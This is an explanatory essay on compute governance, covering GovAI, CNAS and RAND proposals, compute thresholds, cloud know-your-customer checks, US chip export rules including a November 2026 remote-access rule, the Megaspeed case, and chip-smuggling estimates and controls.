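# Compute governance proposals from GovAI, CNAS and RAND: computing power, cloud customers, AI chips and model weights

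## The case for governing AI through computing power

Compute governance means governing artificial intelligence through computing power, which researchers call "compute". Companies train the most capable AI models on tens of thousands of specialised chips, so a government that knows who holds those chips, or decides who may buy them, has some influence over who can build such models. Researchers measure a training run, the process in which a model learns from data, by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

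Between 2023 and 2026, three organisations produced many of the detailed proposals. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a research nonprofit that began at the University of Oxford. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank for defence and foreign policy. RAND, much older and larger, has done research for the US military since the 1940s. A handful of people link the three. Lennart Heim worked on compute at GovAI and then moved to RAND. In 2023, Heim and Janet Egan wrote an early proposal for checking cloud customers, and Egan later joined CNAS. Tim Fist wrote about chip controls at CNAS before leaving for the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank.

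GovAI, CNAS and RAND have all taken grants from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), which treats catastrophic risk from AI as a priority. Brendan Bordelon reported on this money in Politico in 2023. Critics in those articles worried that it pulled Washington towards speculative dangers and towards rules that suit the largest AI companies, though chipmakers and cloud companies later fiercely opposed the most ambitious rule in this area. The shared funding is a good reason to read the proposals alongside outside criticism, but it does not determine whether their arguments hold.

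*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case most fully. Five of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has a stake in how compute is governed. The authors disagree widely about which of the paper's mechanisms, if any, would be desirable.

### Why chips, and not data or algorithms

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. From 2010, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled only about every two years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, therefore requires a very large cluster of chips.

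Such a cluster is detectable because it draws tens of megawatts, fills buildings the size of several football fields, and needs permits and a grid connection. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip doing one user's work cannot do another's at the same time. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and memory. Very few firms can supply the parts. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chip design, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the advanced ones, and TSMC depended on a single firm, ASML, for its most advanced lithography machines.

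Data and algorithms behave differently. Once someone posts a dataset or a method online, others can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original changes nothing. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Sastry and colleagues rate the inputs, and the finished model, like this:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
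| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

They favor acting early because of the trained model's ratings. A single copy runs on relatively few chips, and anyone who steals or downloads a copy can pass it on, so a regulator who waits until deployment may never find all the copies.

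### Seeing, steering and stopping

The paper describes three things a government could do with this lever, under the names visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility means knowing who is building advanced AI. President Biden sought this through Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required developers to notify the government before a training run above 10²⁶ operations and owners of very large clusters to disclose each cluster's location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The related idea of requiring cloud companies to verify their customers has lasted longer.

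Allocation means changing who gets compute, and when. Under one proposal, a "compute reserve", a government or group of governments would buy most or all cutting-edge AI chips at market price, then resell or rent them out at a pace it chose. In one illustration, the operator reviews the risks every six months, fills half of each order and holds back the rest until the next review. Allocation can also widen access. The paper suggests reserving subsidised capacity for developers in the Global South, and it supports existing schemes that give academics time on public supercomputers.

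Enforcement means preventing or punishing violations. Under one proposal, "multiparty control", modified chips would start a very large computing job only after several parties, such as a regulator and an independent auditor, had each approved it with a cryptographic signature. Nuclear weapons have comparable locks. Each party could veto technical work, which could spread power or concentrate it. Sastry and colleagues call this whole class of mechanism highly speculative.

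The papers also describe the risks of governing compute. Records of who uses compute, and for what, could expose private information and trade secrets, and a regulator's files would attract spies. Making compute harder to access could slow economic growth. Central control over chips could help incumbents capture their regulator, or help an authoritarian government entrench itself. Some threats would escape the controls because they require little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, and researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one graphics chip. Denying chips to China also gives Chinese firms a stronger reason to build a supply chain without American parts.

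They respond mainly by proposing narrow controls. They would exempt consumer hardware and small clusters; they estimate that fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 were data-centre AI chips. They would use compute controls only for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, share with regulators only what a rule requires, and review every threshold at least once a year. They also want statutory safeguards, such as public comment on new rules and protection for whistleblowers.

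### What a run of 10²⁶ operations looks like

A rough calculation shows how detectable AI computing power is. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when the paper appeared, has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data, so each might deliver 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

- Work required: 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds
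- Time available: 90 days = 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds
- Chips required: 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 32,000

A system of eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 32,000 of them draw about 41 megawatts before cooling and networking. With only eight chips, the run would take nearly a thousand years. At the rental price Sastry and colleagues assume, $5.60 per chip-hour, it would cost almost $390 million. They say a run of this size would cost at least $100 million, but the calculation in their footnote is for GPT-4, which used a fifth as many operations.

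Large-scale AI computing requires large sites, which leave traces in satellite images, power contracts and purchase records that outsiders can study. For example, Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI trends, includes an estimate that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

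Finding a data center is much easier than knowing what its owner or tenants do inside, because the same chips can train a model or run a chatbot. A developer willing to spend a year on training needs only about 8,000 chips. Executive Order 14110's cluster rule began at 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes roughly 100,000 H100s at the peak speed above. A cluster of 8,000 would have fallen well below that threshold, so only the order's separate rule on training runs would have applied.

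A training run of a given size also becomes harder to spot each year, because the supply of chips keeps growing. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom's shipments of one family of AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 had as much computing power as 2 million H100s. The 32,000 chips in the example amount to less than 2 percent of that. The world's largest sites are still easy to spot, but a regulator would have to ask a site's owner to learn that a tenant was training a model at the 10²⁶ level there.

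### Falling costs

Efficiency gains weaken any control based on size, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance keeps falling.

The cost of training determines who can build a model. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives examples of how that cost has fallen. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of cloud compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed the same performance for a tenth of the price. In both cases, the cost fell by a factor of three to four each year.

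The cost of running a finished model has dropped faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks and found that it fell by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Estimates vary a good deal with the method, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a factor of five to ten a year. But OpenAI made both models in Roodman and Bye's example, so the lower cost does not mean that a small laboratory has learned to train such a model.

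Pilz and colleagues have a reply on training costs, which they put as a simple model. Let *i* be a developer's spending in dollars. Hardware turns dollars into operations, *H*(*i*), and algorithms turn operations into performance:

*p* = *A*(*H*(*i*))

Both functions improve over time, so the same spending buys more performance every year. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance because it requires less investment. The performance effect is that a developer who keeps investing the same amount reaches a higher level. As small laboratories reach last year's frontier, large ones move beyond it.

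The model implies that everyone gains, but it does not determine the size of the leader's advantage. Laggards catch up where performance hits a ceiling, as they did with software for reading handwritten digits, which passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. For general-purpose models, the evidence still favours the leaders. Epoch AI's figures show that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Many algorithmic improvements also help large training runs more than small ones, so they widen the gap even when everyone can read about them. Davidson (2026) discusses this pattern, called scale dependence, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*

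So the reply works for overseeing whoever first reaches a new capability. I would not extend it to keeping an old capability scarce, and a method for making a pathogen is still dangerous when a better model exists elsewhere. Capabilities can spread quickly. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip a year or less behind the frontier. Pilz and colleagues also expect dangerous capabilities to spread, and they value the interval between discovery and spread as time for governments and leading developers to prepare.

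### Training compute as a measure of risk

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose "systemic risk" and gives their developers duties such as evaluation and incident reporting. Executive Order 14110 required notification above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* finds many other policy proposals that rely on compute thresholds.

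Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds are a poor guide to risk, because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker also argued that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. At the time, Hooker headed the research laboratory of Cohere, which sells language models and so has a stake in how they are regulated. Cohere's primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*, suggests remedies including thresholds that move over time and clearer rules for counting operations.

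Developments since then have strengthened the objection. A model can now work through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or produce many answers and select the best. Both methods use compute when the model is run, which a training threshold doesn't measure. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord points out that a model trained below the threshold might in this way match models above it. This has limits, since a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its usual compute might waste most of it. But a threshold revised to cover this compute would have to depend on how each customer uses a model, which is much harder to police than a single number fixed at training. The 13-fold yearly fall in running costs also makes heavy use of a small model affordable to more people.

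Developers have other ways to stay below a compute threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and fine-tuning, further training that typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute.

Defenders of thresholds mostly propose a limited role for them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which Heim wrote with Leonie Koessler, treats them as one tool among many, to be supplemented by tests of a model's actual capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that regulators should not use training compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Thresholds are easier to justify for lighter duties, such as registration. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that registering a large model is a small burden for developers and shows the government who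 is at the frontier, and that there may be no other workable proxy until public agencies can evaluate models well.

This concedes a large part of Hooker's point, and the defence works better for one kind of error than the other. A developer whose harmless model crosses the threshold files some paperwork, but nobody reviews a dangerous model that falls below it. Compute spent running a model, rather than training it, leads to this second error. Controls on the chips themselves are less affected, because heavy use of a model also takes hardware. Most AI compute already went to running models when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

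### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to nonproliferation itself, the aim of keeping powerful AI in few hands. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that it is close to unenforceable as training gets cheaper, since one developer outside the system can undo it. They also think the attempt does harm, because it concentrates power in a few companies and leaves society brittle, with everyone depending on the same few models and nobody practising coping with misuse. They would rather build resilience by finding and fixing software flaws, strengthening the defences attackers have to get past anyway, and reporting incidents so that others can learn from them.

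Recent evidence from cybersecurity supports their case. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. Chip controls cannot recall a published model, but getting patches to users faster would help a great deal.

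Biology is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor. Pilz and colleagues note that some technologies favour the attacker, and that even a very capable protein model may not find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Defences also take time to build, and compute controls provide that time. The two camps are closer than their vocabulary suggests, since Sastry and colleagues also want governments to steer chips towards defensive uses before attackers catch up. They still disagree about whether a delay of perhaps a year justifies the concentration of power that comes with it. I find Narayanan and Kapoor more persuasive on software, but the delay looks more worthwhile for pathogens.

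### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt to put these ideas into law came in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. BIS runs export controls, which require a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. Earlier chip controls had concentrated on China and a limited set of other countries, but the new rule covered the whole world and sorted countries into tiers.

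The United States and 18 allies, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could get almost none. Well over a hundred other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland, each faced a national cap. BIS set the cap in total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. The basic allowance was 790 million through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies that met security conditions could ship more.

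At the rate in the worked example, 50,000 H100s finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 58 days. A middle-tier country could therefore have trained a model at the rule's threshold under the cap, but with far less computing power than the largest American clusters.

The rule was also the first in which BIS required a licence to export model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights and suitable hardware can run it. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless their developers published the weights, and had exceptions for companies based in allied countries.

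Nvidia and Oracle publicly attacked the rule before BIS had even released it, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned in February 2025 that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. The European Commission protested that the rule divided the EU's single market by placing only 10 of its 27 members in the top tier.

On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. BIS cited the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had placed in a second tier. The controls on China stayed in place, and on the same day BIS warned companies around the world against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips.

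## Checking who rents computing power

When the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, its rules covered the sale of chips but not their rental. A Chinese company could still use a cloud provider to run its programs on banned chips in another country. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its export rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An early example was the speech-recognition company iFlytek, which could not buy Nvidia's A100 chips but could rent access to them through third parties, according to CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*.

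American cloud companies also had no duty to verify the identity of any customer, Chinese or not, before renting out AI chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed such a duty. The idea came from banking, where "know your customer" (KYC) laws require a bank to identify its clients, find out who ultimately owns a client company, and report suspicious activity. The scheme would show the US government who was building the most capable models, in the US as well as in China and elsewhere.

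### How the scheme would work

The duties would fall on compute providers, companies such as Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services that rent out access to AI chips in their data centres. Egan and Heim leave open whether to include companies that sell the hardware or use their own chips in-house.

Only very large customers would face the checks. The threshold would start at the number of operations used to train a leading model of the day, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the scheme would at first have covered a handful of models. Government and industry would revise the threshold regularly, lowering it if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous and raising it if society became better at coping with such models.

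A customer this large rarely surprises a provider, because an order for thousands of chips usually goes through a sales team and developers want the chips together in one connected cluster. If a customer's use grew gradually, the provider would track it and act when it reached warning levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

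The provider would first collect a company's proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and details of its directors and board. It would then identify the company's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or controls at least 25 percent of it. It would record each owner's nationality, date of birth, home address and government identification number, and compare all this information with official registries. The customer would also explain in general terms what it would use the computing power for.

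After that, the provider would monitor usage, for instance to spot a customer who had promised only to run a finished model but appeared to be training a new one. It would keep records of the large orders it accepted and refused, and report any customer that fitted the government's "high-risk" profile. Possible warning signs include a place on the Entity List (companies that need a licence to receive US goods), directors with close ties to a country of concern, and money of unclear origin. Another is a request for far more compute than the leading models use, which could alert officials to a sudden advance by a developer of any nationality.

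The government could order a provider to suspend or end service to a customer who broke the rules. Providers that neglected their duties would face fines, and employees who exposed violations could earn a reward. Without enforcement, providers might ignore these duties, as most banks once did with theirs. US regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

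Egan and Heim consider this more precise than a ban on chip sales. Once a chip has left the country, the United States cannot take it back or control its use, and the buyer can combine it with others. With a rented chip, the provider can cut off the customer's access. Since the provider already knows how much computing power each customer uses, a government could permit small rentals, stop large ones, and adjust the limit as risks changed. For the same reason, they opposed a total ban on renting to China, which a bill in Congress had proposed in July 2023. They expected a ban to make American cloud companies lose customers and to push China towards building its own capacity.

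### What a provider can learn from a bill

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed a larger part in regulation for compute providers, who would have four roles. As securers, providers protect the models and data in their buildings from theft. As record keepers, they log how much computing power each customer uses. As verifiers, they check customers' identities and some of their claims about their work. As enforcers, they limit or withdraw service. Airlines already do something similar when they keep passenger records, check passports and refuse boarding. In many cases the provider would keep its records private and hand them over only after a violation or in response to a warrant.

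All this depends on what a provider can learn without reading a customer's code or data. Cloud companies charge by the hour for a known number of chips of a known type, so anyone can estimate the number of operations from the bill. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. At the useful rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second from the first section, that comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP. The bill does not show how busy the chips were, but even at the peak speed given in that section, they could not have performed more than about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

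A customer's bill can also overstate the size of a model's training run, because developers run experiments before and during it. Egan and Heim put the total compute at two to four times what the training itself uses.

Cloud providers can measure how much computing power a customer uses more easily than they can tell what it is used for. Training ties thousands of chips tightly together, so the way a customer wants its chips connected offers a clue, and patterns in network traffic may offer another. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably distinguish a large training run from large-scale use of a finished model. They think providers can't yet tell which data went into a model, or whether its developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's work. "Confidential computing", which uses hardware to hide a customer's data even from the provider, might one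 day let customers prove such details without revealing anything else.

### From cyberattacks to China

The first attempt to require customer checks by law came from concern about hacking. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, who could otherwise rent American servers anonymously and launch attacks from them. Executive Order 14110 added a requirement that these companies report foreign customers who trained highly capable AI models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders.

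The proposal resembled Egan and Heim's scheme, but it would have applied to foreign cloud customers of every size and to no American ones. Heim and colleagues wanted to add domestic customers who used compute on a frontier scale, because an American developer could just as well build a dangerous model. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, including its instruction to collect reports on training.

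Congress focused on China. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' remote use of restricted technology (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The bill had not become law by November, when BIS acted under its existing powers.

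### The November 2026 rule

The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It controls rental indirectly, through the chips. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. If a data centre that already has the chips later takes on such a customer, its owner or operator must get a licence then. The bureau decides each application on its merits, so the rule is not an outright ban.

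The rule applies to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China or Russia. A Chinese company therefore cannot escape the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must vet their customers thoroughly, which for data centres amounts to a know-your-customer duty. They must find out whether any person or company in those places owns or controls a customer, even through intermediaries.

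Supply becomes significant above 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure that the AI Diffusion Rule also used for its national caps. In terms of H100s, the threshold works out as follows:

- TPP of one chip: 990 trillion operations per second × 16 bits ≈ 15,800
- Chips at the threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760
- Useful operations in a year: 760 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10²⁵

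A Chinese developer that rented just under this amount would need about two years to match GPT-4's training run and about ten to reach 10²⁶ operations. The threshold rules out frontier training on a single unlicensed cluster by a wide margin. It limits computing power at any one time, whatever the purpose, so it also restricts how heavily a Chinese company can use a finished model on that cluster.

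Operators cannot get around the limit by spreading chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies across "linked data centers", facilities on a common network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition seems to allow a customer to rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected companies. Those chips would work poorly for training, which needs fast connections between them, but could work well for running many copies of a finished model.

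The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption makes the provider's job harder, because a customer could rent chips for a recommender system and train a language model on them instead, and the provider could not tell this from the number of chip-hours.

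Data centres that already served covered companies above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for many chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, and formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

The rule shares a method with the KYC proposal but serves a narrower purpose:

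| | Egan and Heim's proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Anyone above the threshold, including Americans | Companies based in, or with a parent in, China and other listed places |
| Providers | US cloud companies first, then those of partner countries | Data centres abroad that use controlled chips |
| Measure | Total operations over time | Computing power available at one time |
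| Main tools | Reports to government and power to stop service | Licences for the chips |

The rule provides much less information about frontier AI, because an American or British developer could rent enough chips to train the largest model in the world without triggering the new licence requirement. But it restricts Chinese companies more than Egan and Heim proposed. They wanted to bar only companies on the Entity List from renting above the threshold, and to use the checks to learn whether wider limits were necessary. The rule also appears to leave out chips in American data centres, because those chips have not been exported. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clearer authority over them.

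### Megaspeed

The rule followed months of attention to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that bought Nvidia servers, installed them in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. By Grunewald's estimate, mainland China had received only about 40,000 Nvidia H200 chips under the licences that Washington began granting in December 2025.

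Renting out the chips was generally legal as long as neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Under the new rule, an operation of this size would need a licence, because 136,000 chips would be nearly 180 times the threshold if they were H100s.

The rentals are well documented. US officials also suspect that some of the chips were smuggled into China, but this remains an allegation, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips, but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said that visits to more warehouses had accounted for "substantially" all of them. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that the Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Singapore has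 investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia.

Megaspeed's ownership also matters because Chinese control could make the original chip exports illegal. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, describes a network of owners who may have ties to China. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral.

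The Megaspeed case weakens the argument that rental is easier to control than sales. That argument holds for an American cloud company that keeps honest records and obeys US government orders, but Megaspeed was a foreign provider. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Only someone who controls a data centre can cut off its customers, so the United States could do little about the chips Megaspeed already had.

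Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together "probably make up almost half of China's AI compute". The evidence on particular companies comes from press investigations, criminal cases and Chinese financing documents. To estimate the national total, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China bought legally, smuggled in, made, and rents abroad. Its total is the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and it attributes most of that to domestic companies and the cloud.

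The total is so uncertain that "almost half" could be quite inaccurate. The figure also combines smuggling, which is illegal, with rental, which was mostly legal until November 2026, and the new rule could reduce rental without affecting smuggling. Still, both estimates suggest that rental is far too large to leave out of a policy on chip sales.

### Objections and replies

Cloud customers expect confidentiality and have reason to fear a government record of who is training which models. Egan and Heim answer that their scheme relies on billing data and concerns a few large companies. Heim and colleagues add that privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR mainly protect individuals and place fewer limits on data about companies. These answers are convincing for a rule based only on the quantity of compute, even though the identity checks would collect some executives' home addresses. They are less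 convincing when a rule depends on what the compute is used for, as the exception for recommender systems does, because the provider then has a reason to look more closely at the customer's work.

Customers can also hide behind shell companies or split their orders among cloud companies. Bank customers similarly broke large sums into smaller ones when the law required reports on transactions above $10,000. Egan and Heim suggest that cloud companies compare their customer lists using private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that reveals only the names two lists have in common. Competitors may need reassurance that sharing this information is legal under antitrust law, so Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance. They expected a new US requirement for companies to disclose their real owners to help with shell companies, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed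 in the United States. They also suggest government spot checks, which look more necessary after Megaspeed because a cloud company's compliance office is unlikely to work out ownership that specialist investigators still find unclear.

American rules might drive customers to foreign providers, and Egan and Heim accept that the United States could damage its cloud industry by acting alone. They would start with diplomacy, especially with Japan and the European countries, which host about a quarter of the world's data centres. Later they would set up an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, and they would keep the threat of withholding chips in reserve.

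The November rule includes that threat from the start. It applies to controlled chips wherever they are, and BIS says it will consider import restrictions and tighter export controls against countries that tolerate evasion. This gives Washington leverage over foreign data centres as long as they want American chips, but much less over those that can get enough Chinese chips instead.

Developers with their own data centres pose the most serious problem for the original aim of monitoring frontier AI development. Several leading AI companies run their own data centres or have close partnerships with a cloud company. Heim and colleagues would treat a company that supplies its own computing power as a provider, so that it could not avoid the rules by saying it had no customers. Egan and Heim think this would probably require a new executive order.

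Even with that authority, a government would have no cloud company's records to compare with the reports of a developer that owns its chips. It would need inspectors on the site or evidence from the chips themselves. Heim and colleagues propose using cloud companies as a check because AI companies' reports about themselves may be unreliable.

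## Tracking and restricting AI chips

Limits on who may buy or rent AI chips depend on knowing where the chips are. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes how smugglers often order chips through shell companies in countries not subject to the export controls, then ship them on to China or another restricted country. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, found that BIS, which enforces the controls, has no reliable record of where exported chips should be, so it cannot notice when they go missing.

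BIS also has few people to look for smuggled chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Sellers have little reason to look for smuggling themselves, since exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations.

### Estimates of smuggling

In 2023 Fist and Grunewald guessed that probably hundreds of controlled chips, and possibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. They also simulated a concerted smuggling effort using the two large-scale routes they thought most likely. Depending on the assumptions, such an effort could move anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of chips a year. Fist and Grunewald considered thousands to tens of thousands the most realistic range.

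Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024 was much higher, between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of 140,000. The median would be about 10 percent of the computing power for training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 percent. They started with cases that journalists had reported, allowed for the possibility that some reports were false, and extrapolated to undetected cases.

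One smuggler reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, and Singapore arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million. Sellers said they labelled shipments as tea or toys. Grunewald and Fist found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

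This is good evidence that large-scale smuggling happens, but a weak basis for estimating the total number of chips smuggled. The paper is inconsistent about the lower end of its range. Its model allows for 10,000 chips, but the main text says the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000. Campaigners tend to omit the range. *The Chip Security Act*, a page from the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy group that supports tracking, gives only the figure of 140,000. Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling occurs. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026).

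### Inspecting a random sample

The 2023 paper proposed a registry of exported chips, which owners would update whenever they sold, lost or destroyed one. Every two weeks, BIS would pick chips from the registry at random and tell their owners to present them at short notice.

BIS would not need to find every smuggled chip. Suppose smugglers have taken *N* chips out of a worldwide stock of *S*. One random inspection misses them with probability 1 − *N*/*S*, and *n* inspections all miss them with probability (1 − *N*/*S*)ⁿ. To have confidence *p* of catching at least one, BIS needs

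*n* = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *N*/*S*)

If 10,000 chips out of a stock of 1 million have been smuggled, detecting the smuggling with 90 percent confidence takes about 230 inspections, or about 460 a year if repeated every six months. If the stock is 10 million chips and 10,000 have been smuggled, it takes about ten times as many inspections.

To save money, owners could mail the chip chosen for inspection to a nearby US commercial office, with a deadline too short for them to fetch it from China. Fist and Grunewald estimate that the whole programme would cost about $11 million a year, roughly 5 percent of BIS's budget at the time. Data centres already replace failed chips far more often than they would have to remove chips for inspection.

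The calculation assumes that every chip is in the registry and that the owner cannot predict which one BIS will ask for. The checks also detect smuggling only after it has happened, and they do not disable the missing chips.

### Controls built into the chip

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed building enforcement into the chip itself. Much of the technology already exists for commercial reasons. Apple uses it to stop iPhones from installing unauthorised apps, and Google uses it to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. AMD, Intel and Nvidia sell chips with many of the same features.

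The strongest mechanism proposed is an operating licence. Each AI chip would contain a hardened security module, which would check that the chip's firmware (its built-in software) was genuine and up to date, and that the chip had a current licence key made specifically for it. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue new keys at intervals. If the issuer learned that the owner had acquired the chip illegally, it would stop renewing the licence, and the module would block the chip once the last key expired. Keeping the chip offline would not prevent this, because it would still need new keys.

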